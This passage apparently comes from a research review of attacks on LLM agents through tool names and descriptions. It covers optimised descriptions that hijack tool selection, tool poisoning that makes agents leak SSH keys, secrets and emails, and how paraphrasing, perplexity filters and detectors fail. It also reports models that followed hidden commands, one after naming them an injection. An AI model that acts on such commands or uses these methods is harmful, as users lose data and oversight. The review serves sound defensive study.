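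$$\sum_{q \in Q} P\big(\text{call } t \;\big|\; p_{\text{sys}},\; T \cup \{t\},\; q\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of requests, $T$ the competing tools, $p_{\text{sys}}$ the system prompt, and $P$ the probability that the model calls the attacker's tool. With 100 requests and a probability of 0.2 for each, the sum is 20, the number of calls the provider can expect.

The provider cannot see these probabilities, so it estimates them by counting. In each round, the agent handles the requests with the current text, and the provider records how often the agent selects its tool. A second model then reads the competing tools and all earlier attempts with their selection rates, and writes a new name and description. It is instructed to use subjective wording, slanted factual claims and implied comparisons with competitors, while keeping the text plausible enough to avoid suspicion. After ten rounds,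 the provider keeps the version with the highest selection rate. Companies already test variants of web pages in much the same way.

The experiments covered ten tasks with five suitable services each, so an even split would give each tool 20% of selections. In the main tests, the same model wrote the text and chose the tool. On DeepSeek Chat, the average selection rate rose from 20% to nearly 82%. GPT-OSS-20B reached 74%, but the other four models reached only 34% to 51%.

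A fixed suffix did better than the optimised text on five of the six models. Sneh and colleagues adapted the suffix from hand-written edits that Faghih and colleagues had tested, and added it unchanged to every tool they promoted. On Grok 3 Mini it reached 89%, compared with 51% for the optimised text. The comparison gave the optimised text an advantage, because its figure is the best of ten rounds, while the suffix was tried only once.

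Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Even without access to any requests or competing tools, the search reached a selection rate of about 60%, compared with about 80% with full information. Text written by one model also worked on others, although how well it worked depended mostly on the model choosing the tool. DeepSeek picked the promoted tool about 60% of the time whichever model had written the text, while Gemini and Llama usually picked it 20% to 40% of the time.

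Names mattered as well as descriptions. In one test, two identical tools whose names ended in "1" and "2" had very different selection rates. In rare cases, Gemini failed to improve its tool's selection rate and gave the tool a competitor's name instead. The interface rejected the duplicate, but a registry that allows similar names might not.

### Rewriting every description in neutral language

Sneh and colleagues then tested paraphrasing as a defence, where the model rewrites every tool's description in an objective style before choosing. The table shows average selection rates. The rate without an attack is again about 20%.

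| Model | Optimised text | Optimised text, paraphrased | Text optimised against paraphrasing | Fixed suffix | Fixed suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 63% | 68% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 34% | 47% | 61% | 33% |
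| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 27% | 34% | 38% | 20% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the advantage that came from the suffix, but much less of the advantage that came from optimised text. A suffix made of boasts is easy to separate from the description of what the tool does, but optimised text mixes the bias into that description, so a faithful paraphrase probably preserves some of it. Paraphrasing also leaves the tool's name unchanged, and the attacker has optimised that too.

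An attacker who optimises a description against an agent that already paraphrases recovers some of the effectiveness lost to paraphrasing, and all of it on Qwen and Llama. Paraphrasing is still useful against attackers who do not adapt to it. It also made the overall distribution of choices more even in 60% to 88% of cases on five models, but in only 42% on Llama.

### Why fluent text passes a fluency test

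Another possible defence is to reject suspicious descriptions before they enter the catalogue. Perplexity filtering does this by measuring how well a language model can predict a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some older attacks on language models used strings of odd characters and unrelated words, which have very high perplexity. A filter can catch these strings by rejecting any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

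The filter fails here because a language model wrote the attack text. Language models are built to produce likely words, so their text is easy for another model to predict. Honest descriptions are often terse and full of abbreviations, product names and parameter names, which are harder to predict. Sneh and colleagues measured both kinds of text with GPT-2 and found that the optimised descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, with almost complete overlap between the two ranges. A threshold low enough to stop the attack would also reject many honest tools, and rejecting overly predictable text instead would penalise good writing.

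The abstract lists perplexity filtering among the defences that reduce bias, but the experiment doesn't support this claim for a simple perplexity threshold. The optimised descriptions were also much longer than the originals, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. Sneh and colleagues suggest training a classifier on both features but did not test one. An attacker could respond to such a classifier by asking for shorter text.

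### Definitions that attract calls and collect data

An attacker without usage statistics can run the search on a simulated agent. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from example requests and ordinary tools in public datasets. The attack can change the whole tool definition, including the parameter schema.

A model first generates a batch of definitions. For each one, the simulation measures $p$, the share of requests for which the agent picks that tool. Each definition then becomes the parent of a new batch, and the search gives every new definition the value

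$$V = p + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much improvement over the parent counts. Suppose $\lambda = 1$. A definition picked for 60% of requests, whose parent had 55%, gets 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. Another has only 55%, but its parent had 30%, so it gets 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80 and ranks higher. The search therefore follows changes that are working even before they produce the best tool. It keeps the highest-valued definitions and repeats until one reaches a set selection rate or the rounds run out.

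The finished definition follows the normal format and contains no separate command to the model, so it passes a schema check. Wording that suggested a tool was comprehensive or useful across many domains was especially effective.

Mo and colleagues counted the attack as successful when the agent called the malicious tool, whatever happened afterwards. They tested four models in ten simulated workplaces, including ones for portfolio management and IT operations. The headline success rates of 81% to 95% apply only when the attacker knows the agent's domain and tools. The table compares the search with a simpler attack, in which a model writes an attractive tool definition from one prompt.

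| Model | Domain and tools known: one prompt | Domain and tools known: search | Unknown: one prompt | Unknown: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 95.6% | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.4% | 94.8% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.4% | 94.5% | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 81.4% | 6.8% | 23.1% |

On the last two models, knowledge of the target mattered more than the search. With that knowledge, one prompt achieved most of the effect, and the search added 4 to 12 points.

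The attack stole data through the malicious tool's parameter schema, which listed personal details as inputs. Each agent held an invented user profile with 11 such details, such as a name, address and phone number, and the system prompt marked them as not to be disclosed. When the attacker knew the domain, the measured leakage was within 2 points of the success rate on every model, so an agent that called the tool nearly always filled in the details, with credit card numbers the only notable exception. The three open-weight models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

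Mo and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences. The first rewrites the user's request to remove injected content. It changed the attack's success rate by at most about 5 percentage points in either direction, which is unsurprising because the attack text is in the tool definition, which the rewriting doesn't touch. The second adds rules to the system prompt telling the agent to reject tools that look adversarial or abnormal. These rules lowered the success rate by 0 to 7 points against an attacker who knew the domain and by 6 to 22 points against one who didn't, perhaps because the second attacker's general-purpose definition fits the task less naturally.

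### Attacking an agent without access to it

Shi and colleagues presented the ToolHijacker attack at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. The attacker knows which task to hijack, such as answering weather questions, but cannot see users' requests, the tool library or the number of tools the retriever returns. The attacker also cannot query the target's retriever or model.

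The attacker therefore builds a stand-in for the whole system. A language model invents requests for the chosen task and a small library of relevant and irrelevant tools. The attacker adds a retriever and a model that it can run itself, then searches for the tool definition $d_t$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{m'}\sum_{i=1}^{m'} \mathbb{I}\Big(E'\big(q'_i,\ \text{Top-}k'(q'_i;\ D' \cup \{d_t\})\big) = o_t\Big)$$

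Primes mark the stand-ins. $q'_i$ is one of $m'$ invented requests, $D'$ is the invented library, and $E'$ is the attacker's own model. $\text{Top-}k'$ is the retrieval step described earlier, applied to the stand-in library. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the model outputs $o_t$, the choice of the malicious tool, and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate on the stand-in system. Shi and colleagues used five invented requests and short lists of five tools.

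The description has to get the tool retrieved and then selected, so ToolHijacker writes a separate part for each step, $R$ for retrieval and $S$ for selection, and joins them at the end. A language model writes $R$ to describe a tool that could handle all the invented requests, which puts its embedding close to theirs. ToolHijacker finds $S$ by search. An attacking model writes two variants of the current text, and the stand-in model chooses a tool for every invented request. The search keeps up to ten of the best variants, along with a record of where they failed, and stops when one variant is chosen for every request.

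Shi and colleagues tested each part alone on one task, with GPT-4o making the choice.

| Text in the description | Retriever returns the tool | GPT-4o chooses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ and $S$ | 100% | 99% |
| $R$ only | 100% | 5% |
| $S$ only | 65% | 63% |

With $R$ alone, the tool always reached the short list but had no particular advantage there. With $S$ alone, GPT-4o chose the tool nearly every time it was on the short list, but the retriever left it off in about a third of cases.

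A second version of the attack replaces individual tokens instead of rewriting sentences. It uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output of the attacker's own model. The search for $S$ minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_2 + \beta \mathcal{L}_3$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is low when the model is likely to give the full answer that selects the malicious tool, $\mathcal{L}_2$ is low when it is likely to produce that tool's name, and $\mathcal{L}_3$ is low when the text is fluent. Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 0.1, so fluency had little weight.

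### Why the text works on other models

The main test used 1,000 requests from each of two benchmarks, MetaTool, with 199 benign tools, and ToolBench, with 9,650. The attacker added one malicious tool per task. Text tuned on Llama-3.3-70B made GPT-4o choose the malicious tool for 96.7% of requests on MetaTool and 88.2% on ToolBench. On ToolBench, the retriever returned the malicious tool for 96.1% of requests, so GPT-4o chose it about 92% of the time when it was retrieved. Across all eight target models, the success rate of the sentence-level text ranged from 78% to nearly 100%.

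Ordinary prompt injections, which are commands planted in text that a model reads, did much worse. The five hand-written types that Shi and colleagues tested succeeded for 1% to 28% of requests, largely because text unrelated to the task rarely makes the short list.

Shi and colleagues give two reasons why the optimised text works on systems it was never tuned on. Different retrievers learn similar patterns of meaning, so a text close to weather questions in one is usually close to them in another. Language models are trained on overlapping data with similar methods, so they respond to similar wording. These explanations came after the results, but further tests on one task are consistent with them. The sentence-level attack averaged at least 94% success across the eight target models, whichever of eight models stood in for the target during tuning. The token-level attack depended more on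 the stand-in, and text tuned on Llama-2-7B succeeded only 34% of the time on Llama-3-70B. This may be because the token-level attack uses gradients, which can exploit quirks of a single model, while the sentence-level attack uses persuasive wording that works on many models.

These tests favoured the attacker by requiring the agent to choose exactly one tool by name, with no further work to do. All four retrievers used embeddings, whereas Anthropic's built-in tool search matches words. The same text might do worse there, although $R$ probably shares many words with real requests.

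### Training and detection against ToolHijacker

StruQ and SecAlign are defences that train a model to resist prompt injection. StruQ separates trusted instructions from data and teaches the model to follow only those instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected commands. Neither prevented the attack. The StruQ model chose the malicious tool for 91% to nearly 100% of requests, and the SecAlign model chose it for 85% to 98%.

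Both defences teach a model to ignore commands unrelated to its task when they appear in data. This attack is a different problem because the model has to use the descriptions to choose a tool, and the attack text is about that choice. A model that ignored everything persuasive in a description would also have to ignore much of the information about the tool.

Shi and colleagues also tested four detectors. Known-answer detection asks a model to repeat a secret phrase while ignoring the text being checked, and flags the text if the phrase is missing from the model's output. DataSentinel trains a model specifically for this test. The other two detectors measure perplexity, either over the whole text or in short windows, with thresholds set on a sample of benign tools. Each benchmark contained ten malicious definitions per version of the attack.

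| Detector | Sentence-level text missed, both benchmarks | Token-level text missed, MetaTool | Token-level text missed, ToolBench | Honest ToolBench tools wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.01% |
| DataSentinel | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2.61% |
| Perplexity | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.85% |
| Perplexity in windows | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2.99% |

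With only ten definitions per cell, the differences between detectors mean little. The two versions of the attack differ in a more informative way. Replacing single tokens left some awkward phrases that a perplexity test could find, while rewriting whole sentences left none. The windowed test also raised many false alarms on ToolBench, where it flagged almost 290 benign tools and caught two malicious ones.

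Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, dispute that ToolHijacker's text is inconspicuous. They report that it contains forceful commands to choose the tool, which scanners built for MCP tools easily detect. Both findings can be true. A scanner that looks for commands will catch the text, but a detector that looks for a change of task can miss it, because a command to pick a certain tool is still about tool selection.

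### Hiding the commands, or hiding the competition

Dai and colleagues designed an attack that uses no such commands and needs no access to the target. A small model, Qwen3-8B, repeatedly rewrites an honest tool's description using feedback from a stand-in agent. The feedback includes the new text's perplexity and whether the agent chose the malicious tool, the tool it imitates, some other tool or none. The attack thus incorporates the fluency test, since the model has to revise the text again if its perplexity is higher than that of the honest description.

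With this feedback alone, the attack succeeded only 40% of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore also show the rewriting model examples of descriptions that succeeded and failed, to guide its changes. With all components in place, the attack succeeded in 83% of trials on average and up to 92% on GPT-5, which was not used in the search. Five detectors caught at most 4.25% of the descriptions. Human participants also rated them less suspicious than text from competing attacks, which matters because some hosts show the description when they ask a user to approve a call.

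Another approach is to leave the agent no honest tool to choose. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, fill the retriever's entire short list with the attacker's tools. The attacker needs a set of likely requests and its own embedding model, but no access to the target's retriever or existing tools. A language model writes many candidate tools, each meant to fit a small random sample of those requests. A program then picks the most useful ones. If $N(q)$ is the number of the attacker's tools whose embeddings lie within a set distance of request $q$, the program tries to maximise

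$$\sum_{q} \min\{k,\ N(q)\}$$

without exceeding a fixed number of tools. With $k = 5$, a sixth tool near the same request adds nothing, so the program moves on to requests with fewer than five. One tool can serve many similar requests, which keeps the total small. On ToolBench, agents picked one of the attacker's tools for up to 95% of requests when those tools made up about 1% of the catalogue. In a catalogue of 10,000 tools, that is roughly 100 entries.

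Defences applied when the agent selects a tool cannot restore tools that the retriever never returned. Choosing at random among suitable tools, as Blankenstein and colleagues proposed, would not help either, because the attacker would own every candidate.

### From a call to actual harm

All of these attacks except the theft of personal data count as successful when the agent picks or calls the tool. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also optimises what the tool returns after the call. It first writes names and descriptions in five persuasive styles and keeps those that attract the most calls. It then writes misleading tool outputs. After each attempt, one model analyses the full record of the agent's reasoning and calls to identify why the attack fell short, and another revises the tool accordingly.

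Li and colleagues tried to make agents waste tokens, reveal a secret key, change a configuration file or fail the user's task. They ran the attack on a benchmark of 95 real-world tasks and 527 tools. Optimising a malicious tool for one task and one aim cost about $3 in model fees.

| Result | GLM-4.6, used in the search | Average of four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent called the malicious tool | 93.6% | 63.6% |
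| Cost of a task under the token-wasting attack | 32.4 times normal | 2.7 times normal |
| Tasks in which one of the other three aims succeeded, on average | 74.4% | 24.5% |

Text that attracted calls carried over to new models much better than outputs that caused harm. GPT-5 called the malicious tool in 65% to 76% of tasks but never revealed the key or changed the configuration file. The attack did make it fail the user's task in 22% of cases. The call rates need some caution because they count any call during a task and, at least in the token-wasting tests, the malicious tool replaced an honest one instead of competing with it.

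Paraphrasing did less here than in Sneh and colleagues' experiments. It lowered the average call rate across five models from 80.7% to 72.5%, but the rate did not change on GPT-5 and rose by about 10 points on Qwen3-Max. Flagging tools with a perplexity above 100 would have caught 43.9% of the honest ones and 8% to 33% of the malicious ones, although the malicious texts included tool outputs as well as definitions. A small model acting as an auditor flagged 5% to 33% of the malicious tools, depending on the attacker's aim, and no honest ones.

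The most effective defence, tested only on GLM-4.6, acted after the agent had chosen a tool. Li and colleagues labelled outside tools' outputs as untrusted and local files as confidential, then checked each further call against those labels to restrict what the model could do with information. The agent still called the malicious tool in 74% to 86% of tasks, but theft of the key fell from 66% to 21%, and forced failure of the user's task fell from 93% to 11%.

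### How old the tested models are

All the models in the original tests of ToolTweak, the Attractive Metadata Attack and ToolHijacker are now outdated. ToolHijacker's eight targets, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier. The exact success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well these attacks would work on an agent in use at the end of 2026.

Li and colleagues partly repeated the earlier work, using models from the second half of 2025. Tool definitions made with the Attractive Metadata Attack drew calls in 59% to 76% of tasks on GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2. That is below the original headline range, but the tasks and tools were different. Wang and colleagues' advertising styles drew calls in 17% to 32% of tasks.

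The evidence for models released in 2026 is less direct, because Wang's trials with GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini used hand-written text. In those trials, assertive wording and praise still influenced which tools the models chose. Greater capability alone has not made models harder to attract. When not under attack, GPT-5 completed 76% of the benchmark's tasks and Kimi K2 completed 47%, but GPT-5 called A2M's malicious tools more often. Dai and colleagues also had their highest success rate with GPT-5.

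## Commands hidden in tool descriptions

The attacks described so far work only if the agent calls the attacker's tool. Tool poisoning can work whichever tool the agent calls, because the model can act on commands in a tool definition as soon as the definition is in its context.

### How a poisoned description takes effect

Suppose a user has connected an agent to an email server and to a second server that offers a currency converter. The converter's description starts with an accurate account of what the tool does, followed by a few lines instructing the model to send a copy of every outgoing email to an "archive" address that belongs to the attacker. These lines include a technical-sounding reason for the copying.

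1. The host requests the tool list from both servers and places all the definitions in the model's context.
2. Later, the user asks the agent to email a colleague about a contract.
3. The model reads the request together with every definition. It treats the line about archiving as a rule of the system it works in and adds the attacker's address to the call.
4. The email server, which is honest, sends the message to both recipients.

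The converter never runs, and the log shows a single call to a tool that the user trusts.

Unlike a description written to win selection, a poisoned description does not have to beat similar tools, and it can affect requests unrelated to its own tool. But it does have to be in the model's context. This is harder if the host uses tool search, because the attacker has to get the converter's definition loaded before the user sends an email, and the two tasks have little in common.

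### The disclosure of April 2025

The term "tool poisoning attack" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security research company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The notification describes two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

In the first experiment, the malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a text note. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to copy the contents of two files into the note and to distract the user with an explanation of how addition works. One file stored settings, and often credentials, for the user's other MCP servers. The other was a private SSH key, which gives access to remote computers. Cursor's agent read the files and sent them. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but even its expanded dialog left out the part of the input that contained the key.

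This version still needed a call to the poisoned tool, because the note carried the data out. The second experiment did not need that call. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with another addition tool. That tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all emails to the attacker's address. The agent sent them there even when the user had named a different recipient. Its messages to the user never mentioned the change, which appeared only in the inputs of the email call.

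Invariant Labs called this second technique shadowing, but some later work uses the word differently. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) applies it to a tool that copies a legitimate tool's name or description to intercept its calls, which is closer to name squatting.

The disclosure showed that the attack could work, but the experiments covered only one host and the disclosure reported no success rate. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users the full descriptions, pin the approved versions, and restrict the flow of data between servers. It pointed readers to its own security product for restricting data flow.

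### How often it worked in 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied advertising styles in MPMA, made the first large measurement of such attacks in *MCPTox*. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models. In each case, the model received an ordinary request and the definition of one poisoned tool alongside those of the server's real tools.

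The researchers recorded the tool call the model wrote in reply but did not run any tools. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. They compared three types of attack.

| What the hidden commands do | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Divert the agent to another tool when the user asks for the poisoned tool's function, such as the time | 36.7% |
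| Divert the agent during an unrelated task, under the pretext of a background check | 26.7% |
| Change an input of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |

The third type is essentially Invariant Labs' shadowing attack. Wang and colleagues suggest it worked best because the agent still calls the tool the user's request requires, so only one value looks out of place.

The average success rate over all three types was 36.5%. It covers 20 agents built on 16 models, because the researchers tested four Qwen3 models both with and without reasoning. The rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused more often than any other model, but still in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the hidden commands, but in 18.9% of failures the model called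 the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count these calls as successes because they would be less stealthy, so the success rates understate how often the hidden text influenced the model.

A bare command rarely worked. The effective descriptions stated when to act, what to do, and why it was supposedly necessary. Wang and colleagues took commands from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides them in tool outputs, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these commands succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the team's own text. They suspect that a command in a tool's output gets attention because it is the newest text in the context. In a description, the same command is one fixed line among many and isn't tied to any particular situation.

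Making the commands more emphatic raised their success rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average. But on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tag that marked the text as important cut the success rate for changed inputs from 47.7% to 6.4%. The tag may have made the text easier for that model to recognise as an attack.

### The claim that capable models are easier to exploit

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. The best evidence comes from testing Qwen3 with and without reasoning, since nothing else about the model changed. Reasoning raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 points at all four model sizes.

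The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker. Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable than Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than Qwen3-8B, and the largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 34.3%, far below the 61.8% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern by running real tools and checking the state of the workspace afterwards. Commands in tool descriptions succeeded in 67% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4, 52% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 49% with GPT-5. The rate was 18% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and below 5% for the other six models, which were all small or older.

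GPT-4o-mini's rate was only 2.6% in this benchmark, compared with 61.8% in MCPTox. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because Zhang and colleagues added a direct command to the end of an honest description, with no trigger or justification. GPT-5 followed such commands in about half the trials, but in only 0.3% when the command was in a tool's output and disguised as a message from the user. This suggests that a model can learn to ignore commands in tool outputs and still follow those in providers' tool descriptions.

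### Twelve frameworks and a server that receives the stolen data

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested newer models and examined whether the software around the model offers any protection. Developers often build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that connects a model to tools. The study covers 11 frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, and one setup that calls the model through OpenAI's API with no framework.

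The researchers combined these 12 configurations with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 trials. In each trial, the agent had access to an honest server, with tools for reading and writing files and sending web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned definitions. The workspace contained a file with a unique secret marker. The user's request was harmless, but the hidden commands directed data to a separate server, which recorded everything it received.

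Excluding errors and combinations the frameworks did not support left 9,215 trials. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, or 22.9%. Shaikh and Montaruli divide these successes into three tiers by strength of evidence.

| Evidence | Trials | Share of successes | Share of all valid trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a call that served the attack, but the receiving server recorded nothing | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
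| The receiving server recorded a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the receiving server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The overall rate therefore measures how often agents acted on the hidden commands. Confirmed theft occurred in 2.8% of trials, but that figure probably understates what a real attacker could obtain. In 1,067 of the first-tier trials, the agent put the receiving server's address into a call to one of the malicious server's tools. That tool recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without sending a web request. A real attacker would control this tool and could read anything the agent passed to it. In another 290 trials, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing.

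When the researchers repeated the full run, the overall rate was within 0.1 points of the first, and 93.5% of individual trials had the same outcome. They also read 1,259 transcripts by hand to check the automatic verdicts.

### Why the framework made almost no difference

Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The one without a framework was among them, at 25.3%, so the frameworks in the other eight added little or no protection. This is because, according to an inspection of the code, every framework passed the provider's description to the model unchanged and none checked it for commands.

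Two frameworks had lower rates by accident. One was Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, which does not allow two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so the framework stopped with an error before the model read anything. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 250 such trials as resisted. Without them, the rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the main group's.

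AG2 had a rate of 4.6%, and the receiving server recorded no requests from it. The model still issued the outgoing request, but the part of AG2 that executes tool calls rarely completed it. A different configuration might complete the request, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice.

The rate was higher than usual in smolagents, at 34.4%. This framework presents tools to the model as Python code instead of structured definitions, which the researchers think makes safety training based on the usual format less effective.

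The researchers wrote their own connecting code for LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, smolagents and LlamaIndex, and it kept the malicious tool when two tools had the same name. They added this step because the standard connectors would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the two definitions. This may have made the frameworks look more alike than they are. A developer who used the standard connectors might have had some of the accidental protection that Pydantic AI gave.

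The averages also hide variation within individual models. A given model's rate typically varied by about 10 points across the nine similar configurations, and Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5. The choice of framework can therefore affect a particular model's rate, even though no framework in the group was safer overall.

### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered far more.

| Developer | Attack success rate of each model |
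|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6%; DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
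| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5 acted on the hidden commands in 2 of 465 valid trials. The provider's content filter blocked dozens of other requests before the model produced any output, and the researchers excluded these as errors. The filter stopped the attack in those trials, but also the user's harmless task.

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 trials (42%). In MCPTox, every model had refused in less than 3% of cases. Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 complied and showed no sign of recognising the attack.

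The attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 10 trials, but in 4 of those the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call that sent the data anyway. A safety check that looked only for such a statement would have recorded these 4 trials as successful defences.

### Whether the newer results overturn the earlier claim

In the 2026 figures, more capable models were not consistently easier to exploit. Anthropic's newer models had rates below 2%, while its previous generation had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. But Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor and also more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invested in alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended, but they did not examine that training.

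A narrower version of the earlier claim is still plausible. Models that are better at following instructions may be easier to exploit unless their developers also train them to distrust instructions from tool providers. The Qwen3 and Mistral results are consistent with this, and Anthropic's results show that more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable.

A low rate can also have causes other than resistance. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in the later study. In MCPTox, the model only had to write a suitable call. In the later study, a framework also had to accept and issue the call, and stealing the secret took at least two steps, reading the file and sending its contents. A model that follows hidden commands but is poor at using tools would look vulnerable in the first test and safe in the second. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model handled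 the same tasks without a poisoned tool, so their data cannot separate caution from incompetence. This limitation matters for DeepSeek-R1 and possibly Gemma 3, but less for Opus 4.8, which gave its reasons for refusing.

The scenarios also came from published techniques and used the same text for every model. Newer models may have seen similar attacks in training, and an attacker who adapted the wording to a particular model might succeed more often. The researchers ran the tests in July 2026 on 18 models, none from Google's Gemini series.

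### Which commands worked, including shadowing and redefinition

Shaikh and Montaruli also report results by class of attack. The table shows 8 of their 14 classes.

| Attack class | Successes / valid trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding (steering the values that the agent enters into a call) | 108 / 208 | 51.9% |
| Direct commands in descriptions | 1,460 / 5,359 | 27.2% |
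| Confused deputy (getting a trusted tool to misuse its access) | 161 / 627 | 25.7% |
| Commands in annotations | 50 / 206 | 24.3% |
| Semantic shadowing | 29 / 208 | 13.9% |
| Dynamic registration | 8 / 209 | 3.8% |
| False claims of authority at the protocol level | 7 / 210 | 3.3% |
| Invisible or encoded characters | 0 / 209 | 0.0% |

Direct commands account for most of the successes largely because 26 of the 45 scenarios use them. Each class with about 210 trials contains only one scenario, so its success rate may depend heavily on how the researchers worded that scenario. Parameter binding is one of these classes, but its high rate agrees with MCPTox, where changing an input also worked best.

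The 13.9% for semantic shadowing is similarly uncertain, and it leaves out some of what Invariant Labs meant by shadowing. Some of the most effective scenarios named a legitimate tool and told the agent to use it to send data to the attacker, but the researchers classified these as cross-tool references. The 46.7% for changed inputs in MCPTox matches the original attack more closely, although it was measured on older models.

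The study lists redefinition, which means changing a tool after registration, as an attack class but reports no separate rate for it. The similar-sounding dynamic registration scenario only tested a description that claimed a tool had been registered during the session. Its 3.8% rate is therefore weak evidence about real changes after approval.

One scenario combined an instruction in Chinese or German with the claim that sending the data was a compliance requirement. It succeeded in 66.0% of trials. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that models' safety training is weaker outside English, but the scenario changed both the language and the justification, so either could explain the result. A reviewer who reads only English may also miss instructions in another language.

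### The dispute over who should stop it

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, and all five reports came back rejected. The reports did not all concern poisoned descriptions.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on a server's information exactly as it receives it, so validation belongs elsewhere |
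| LangChain | Skipped validation of tool inputs | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control a server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
| The MCP software kit | Changes after approval | Hosts should review tool calls, because an attacker controls any notice of a change |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users choose which servers to trust and should vet them like any other outside service |

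AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the related framework used in the experiments. The only recipient to concede anything was deepset, which promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli call the outcome an accountability vacuum. The maintainers of the protocol's software kit hold the host responsible, while framework developers hold users or other layers responsible. The only defence that worked in the tests was the model's training, which no provider guarantees. Shaikh and Montaruli want the protocol to mark which text is description and which is instruction, and they want frameworks to check descriptions and ask for approval when one changes.

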